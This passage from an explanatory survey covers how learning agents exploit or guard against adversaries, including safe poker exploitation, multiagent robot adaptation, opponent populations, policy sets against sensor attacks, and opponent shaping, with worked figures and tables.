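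The caution makes the program slow to exploit weaknesses. Against 12 opponents whose mistakes were small and spread over many decisions, it began exploiting only one within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000. It could easily miss the weaknesses of an opponent that changes its habits more often than that. Probing for weaknesses is also risky because it means departing from the safe strategy. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) extends the budget to these probes, so that every strategy the player tries, even one meant only to gather information, stays above the same floor.

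All these methods need a safe strategy to start from. Nobody can compute an exact equilibrium for a game as large as no-limit Texas hold 'em, so *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) replaces the game's true value with the worst-case payoff of the player's approximate strategy. This makes the method usable in more games, but a poorer approximation gives a weaker guarantee.

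### Adapting to one opponent and losing to another

A worst case is harder to calculate for a robot, which can move in endlessly many ways. In *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition*, Shen and How (2022) measured the danger by experiment. In each of two simulated robots, a swimmer and an "ant", two agents controlled different parts of the body. The learner received rewards for moving the body forward, and its opponent for moving it backward.

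Shen and How trained five policies for each side against one another. They then trained a new opponent, the first exploiter, to beat the learner, and gave the learner a record of ten episodes against it. While the learner adapted to the first exploiter, a second exploiter, which began as a copy of the first, reacted by continuing to train against the learner.

The learner practised against a model of its opponent. Training made the model imitate the first exploiter's recorded moves, kept it close to the five earlier opponents, and rewarded it for beating the learner. Shen and How left out each of these three parts in turn. In the table, an adaptation score of 1 means the learner did as well against the first exploiter as one trained directly against it. A robustness score of 1 means the learner did as well against the second exploiter as one trained only against the five earlier opponents.

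| What the learner trained against | Swimmer: adaptation | Swimmer: robustness | Ant: adaptation | Ant: robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first exploiter itself | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| The five earlier opponents | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Model not kept close to earlier opponents | 0.67 | −0.92 | 0.76 | −0.60 |
| Model not rewarded for beating the learner | 0.52 | 1.07 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
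| Full model | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

A learner that adapted without regard to earlier opponents did well against the first exploiter. Against the second, it did worse than even the learner trained only on the first. Keeping the model close to the earlier opponents removed most of this weakness but reduced adaptation by about a fifth to a quarter. The full model still achieved only 50% to 60% of the adaptation from direct training.

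Shen and How chose the weights of the different parts after seeing how the learner did against both exploiters, so the scores are probably somewhat inflated. As with KataGo, the second exploiter gives only a lower limit on what the best possible opponent could do.

### Practising against many opponents

Training against five earlier opponents protected the learner by keeping it from specialising against any one of them. Training against a larger population extends this idea. The best-known example is AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained in 2019 to play the strategy game StarCraft II at Grandmaster level. AlphaStar learned in a "league" of programs that kept developing new strategies and counter-strategies against one another, so it couldn't succeed by beating only the latest opponent.

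The population of opponents has to be varied as well as strong. KataGo practised against a series of attackers over nine rounds, but they all used forms of the cyclic attack, and new forms still beat it. *L2E* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) generates opponents meant to be both strong and varied. Its learner plays a few games against each opponent and adjusts, and training improves how well it plays *after* adjusting. L2E makes the opponents strong by training them to beat the adjusted learner, and varied by rewarding them for producing games that differ from one another's.

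In two poker games and a simple soccer game, the learner adapted quickly to opponents it had never met. But it learned to exploit opponents, which doesn't guarantee safety against one that pretends to be weak. Li and Huang make the same point about more recent programs of this kind, including poker programs from 2026. These programs act on what they have learned about the opponent, so how much they can lose depends on whether what they learned is right.

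Generating the opponents also takes a lot of training, because developers have to train many good players to deploy one. Nobody can list in advance every style of play an adversary might invent.

### A set of policies

A learner can also keep several policies and switch between them. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) do this in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* to protect robots from an attacker that slightly distorts their observations, such as the measured angle of a joint. The usual defence, a single policy trained for the worst attack, tends to be too cautious when the attack is weak or absent.

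Liu and colleagues prove that the most ambitious version of switching is impossible. No algorithm can always come close to the best of all possible policies, whatever the attacker does, in a number of episodes that grows reasonably with the size of the task. If the learner instead picks from a fixed set of K policies, the EXP3 algorithm gives a guarantee. As a share of the highest possible reward per episode, after T episodes,

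average regret ≤ 2 × √(K × ln K / T) + gap

where the gap is the most that any policy outside the set could beat the best one inside it, against some attacker. With 5 policies and 800 episodes, the first term is about 20%. With 1,000 policies it would be nearly 600%, which guarantees nothing. The set therefore has to be small, but a small set may leave a large gap. Liu and colleagues construct a task with just two situations and two actions in which any set of fewer than 2^H policies leaves a substantial gap, where H is the number of steps in an episode. For 20 steps, that is more than a million policies.

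They build the set one policy at a time. Each new policy is the one that most improves on every mixture of the existing ones against some attacker, so the set doesn't fill up with near-copies. With five policies, it compared as follows with the best of three earlier defences for each robot:

| Robot | No attack: best earlier defence | No attack: set of five | Strongest attack: best earlier defence | Strongest attack: set of five |
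|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 | 3,652 | 2,579 | 2,896 |
| Walker2d | 4,178 | 6,319 | 2,722 | 5,803 |
| Halfcheetah | 6,289 | 7,095 | 4,269 | 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,596 | 5,769 | 3,164 | 4,312 |

The figures are average rewards per episode. The set of policies did better in every row, although some of its leads are small compared with the variation between episodes. Three policies were enough to beat the earlier defences. The impossible cases may therefore be rare in practice. Liu and colleagues note that their hard example for switching requires the attacker to disguise one situation as a completely different one, which small distortions of a robot's sensors might not do.

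Training took about twice as long as for the earlier defences. The robot also needed up to 800 episodes to find its best policy against an unfamiliar attack, and the attacker could do damage in each one. The changing attacks in the tests switched on and off at regular intervals or at random, so they didn't respond to the robot's choices. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks that do respond, because it uses ordinary regret.

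### Changing how the adversary learns

In *opponent shaping*, a learner counts the effect of its actions on what the other side learns. An ordinary learner changes its policy x in the direction that most improves its payoff V(x, y), treating the adversary's policy y as fixed. A learner that shapes its opponent improves

V(x, y + Δy(x))

instead, where Δy(x) is how the adversary's policy will change after experiencing x. An early method of this kind, from 2017, is LOLA, short for learning with opponent-learning awareness.

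Suppose the adversary that demands a payment of 0.2, and loses 0.1 itself each time it punishes a refusal by 0.8, starts by making the demand in every round. After each period, it changes the share of rounds with a demand by the average amount it earned per demand. If the learner always refuses, each demand earns the adversary −0.1, so the share falls by 10 percentage points a period and reaches zero after ten periods. The learner's average loss per round is 0.8 in the first period, 0.72 in the second, and so on, for a total of 4.4. If it always paid, it would lose 0.2 per round in every period, so refusing is better if the game lasts longer than 22 periods. An ordinary learner would keep paying forever because it would compare only the loss of 0.8 from refusing with the loss of 0.2 from paying.

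The result depends on how the adversary learns. If it changed its behaviour a tenth as fast, the gains from refusing would exceed the losses only after 202 periods, and if it didn't learn at all, they never would. Shen and How call knowledge of the opponent's learning process a very strong assumption in competitive settings, where opponents have good reason to hide it. A steering adversary also shapes the learner, so if both sides try shaping, each may misjudge the other.

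An agent can influence its opponent more simply by settling on a policy first. When Gallego and colleagues had two ordinary Q-learners play the game of chicken, the learners' play never stabilised. If one learner also modelled its opponent, which required only predicting the opponent's moves, it reached its preferred outcome, in which the opponent gave way.

### Which remedy fits

Minimax play and safe exploitation suit zero-sum games, where the learner cannot gain by cooperating with the adversary. In a mixed-motive game, both sides can gain by cooperating, so preparing only for the worst can be very wasteful. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the worst-case choice is always to defect, which guarantees a payoff of at least 1, while mutual cooperation gives each player 3. As a compromise, *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) has the player assume that the other side will do whatever is worst for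 the player with some probability and otherwise pursue its own interests. Damer and Gini's *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* lets the player set its confidence in a prediction and the risk it will tolerate. Shaping is most useful in mixed-motive games, because the learner can reward an opponent for changing as well as deter it.

If the defender knows the likely attacks, it can train against them and keep a small set of policies to choose from. This works well for a robot whose sensors can be off by only a limited amount. If the adversary can invent new attacks, as scammers and Go attackers do, it is safer to randomise or to calculate the worst case before acting, because neither defence relies on a list of known attacks. But both still assume that the defender knows what the adversary can do, and choosing between two roads at random, for example, doesn't help if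 an ambusher can wait on both.

The harm a mistake can do also matters. Switching between policies, holding an action for several rounds and probing for weaknesses all require the learner to suffer some harm in order to learn, which is acceptable for a spam filter but not for a self-driving car near a child. Randomising doesn't solve this. If the ambush added 1,000 to the traveller's loss instead of 10, tossing the coin would still be the best way to choose between the two roads, but the expected loss would be 502. Staying at home, with a loss of 20, would be far better, though it would be worse than the coin with the original ambush. Permanent avoidance can therefore be the right choice when the harm is great and the adversary can't reach the alternative. Its drawback here is that it leaves both roads to the ambusher, which may be all he wanted.
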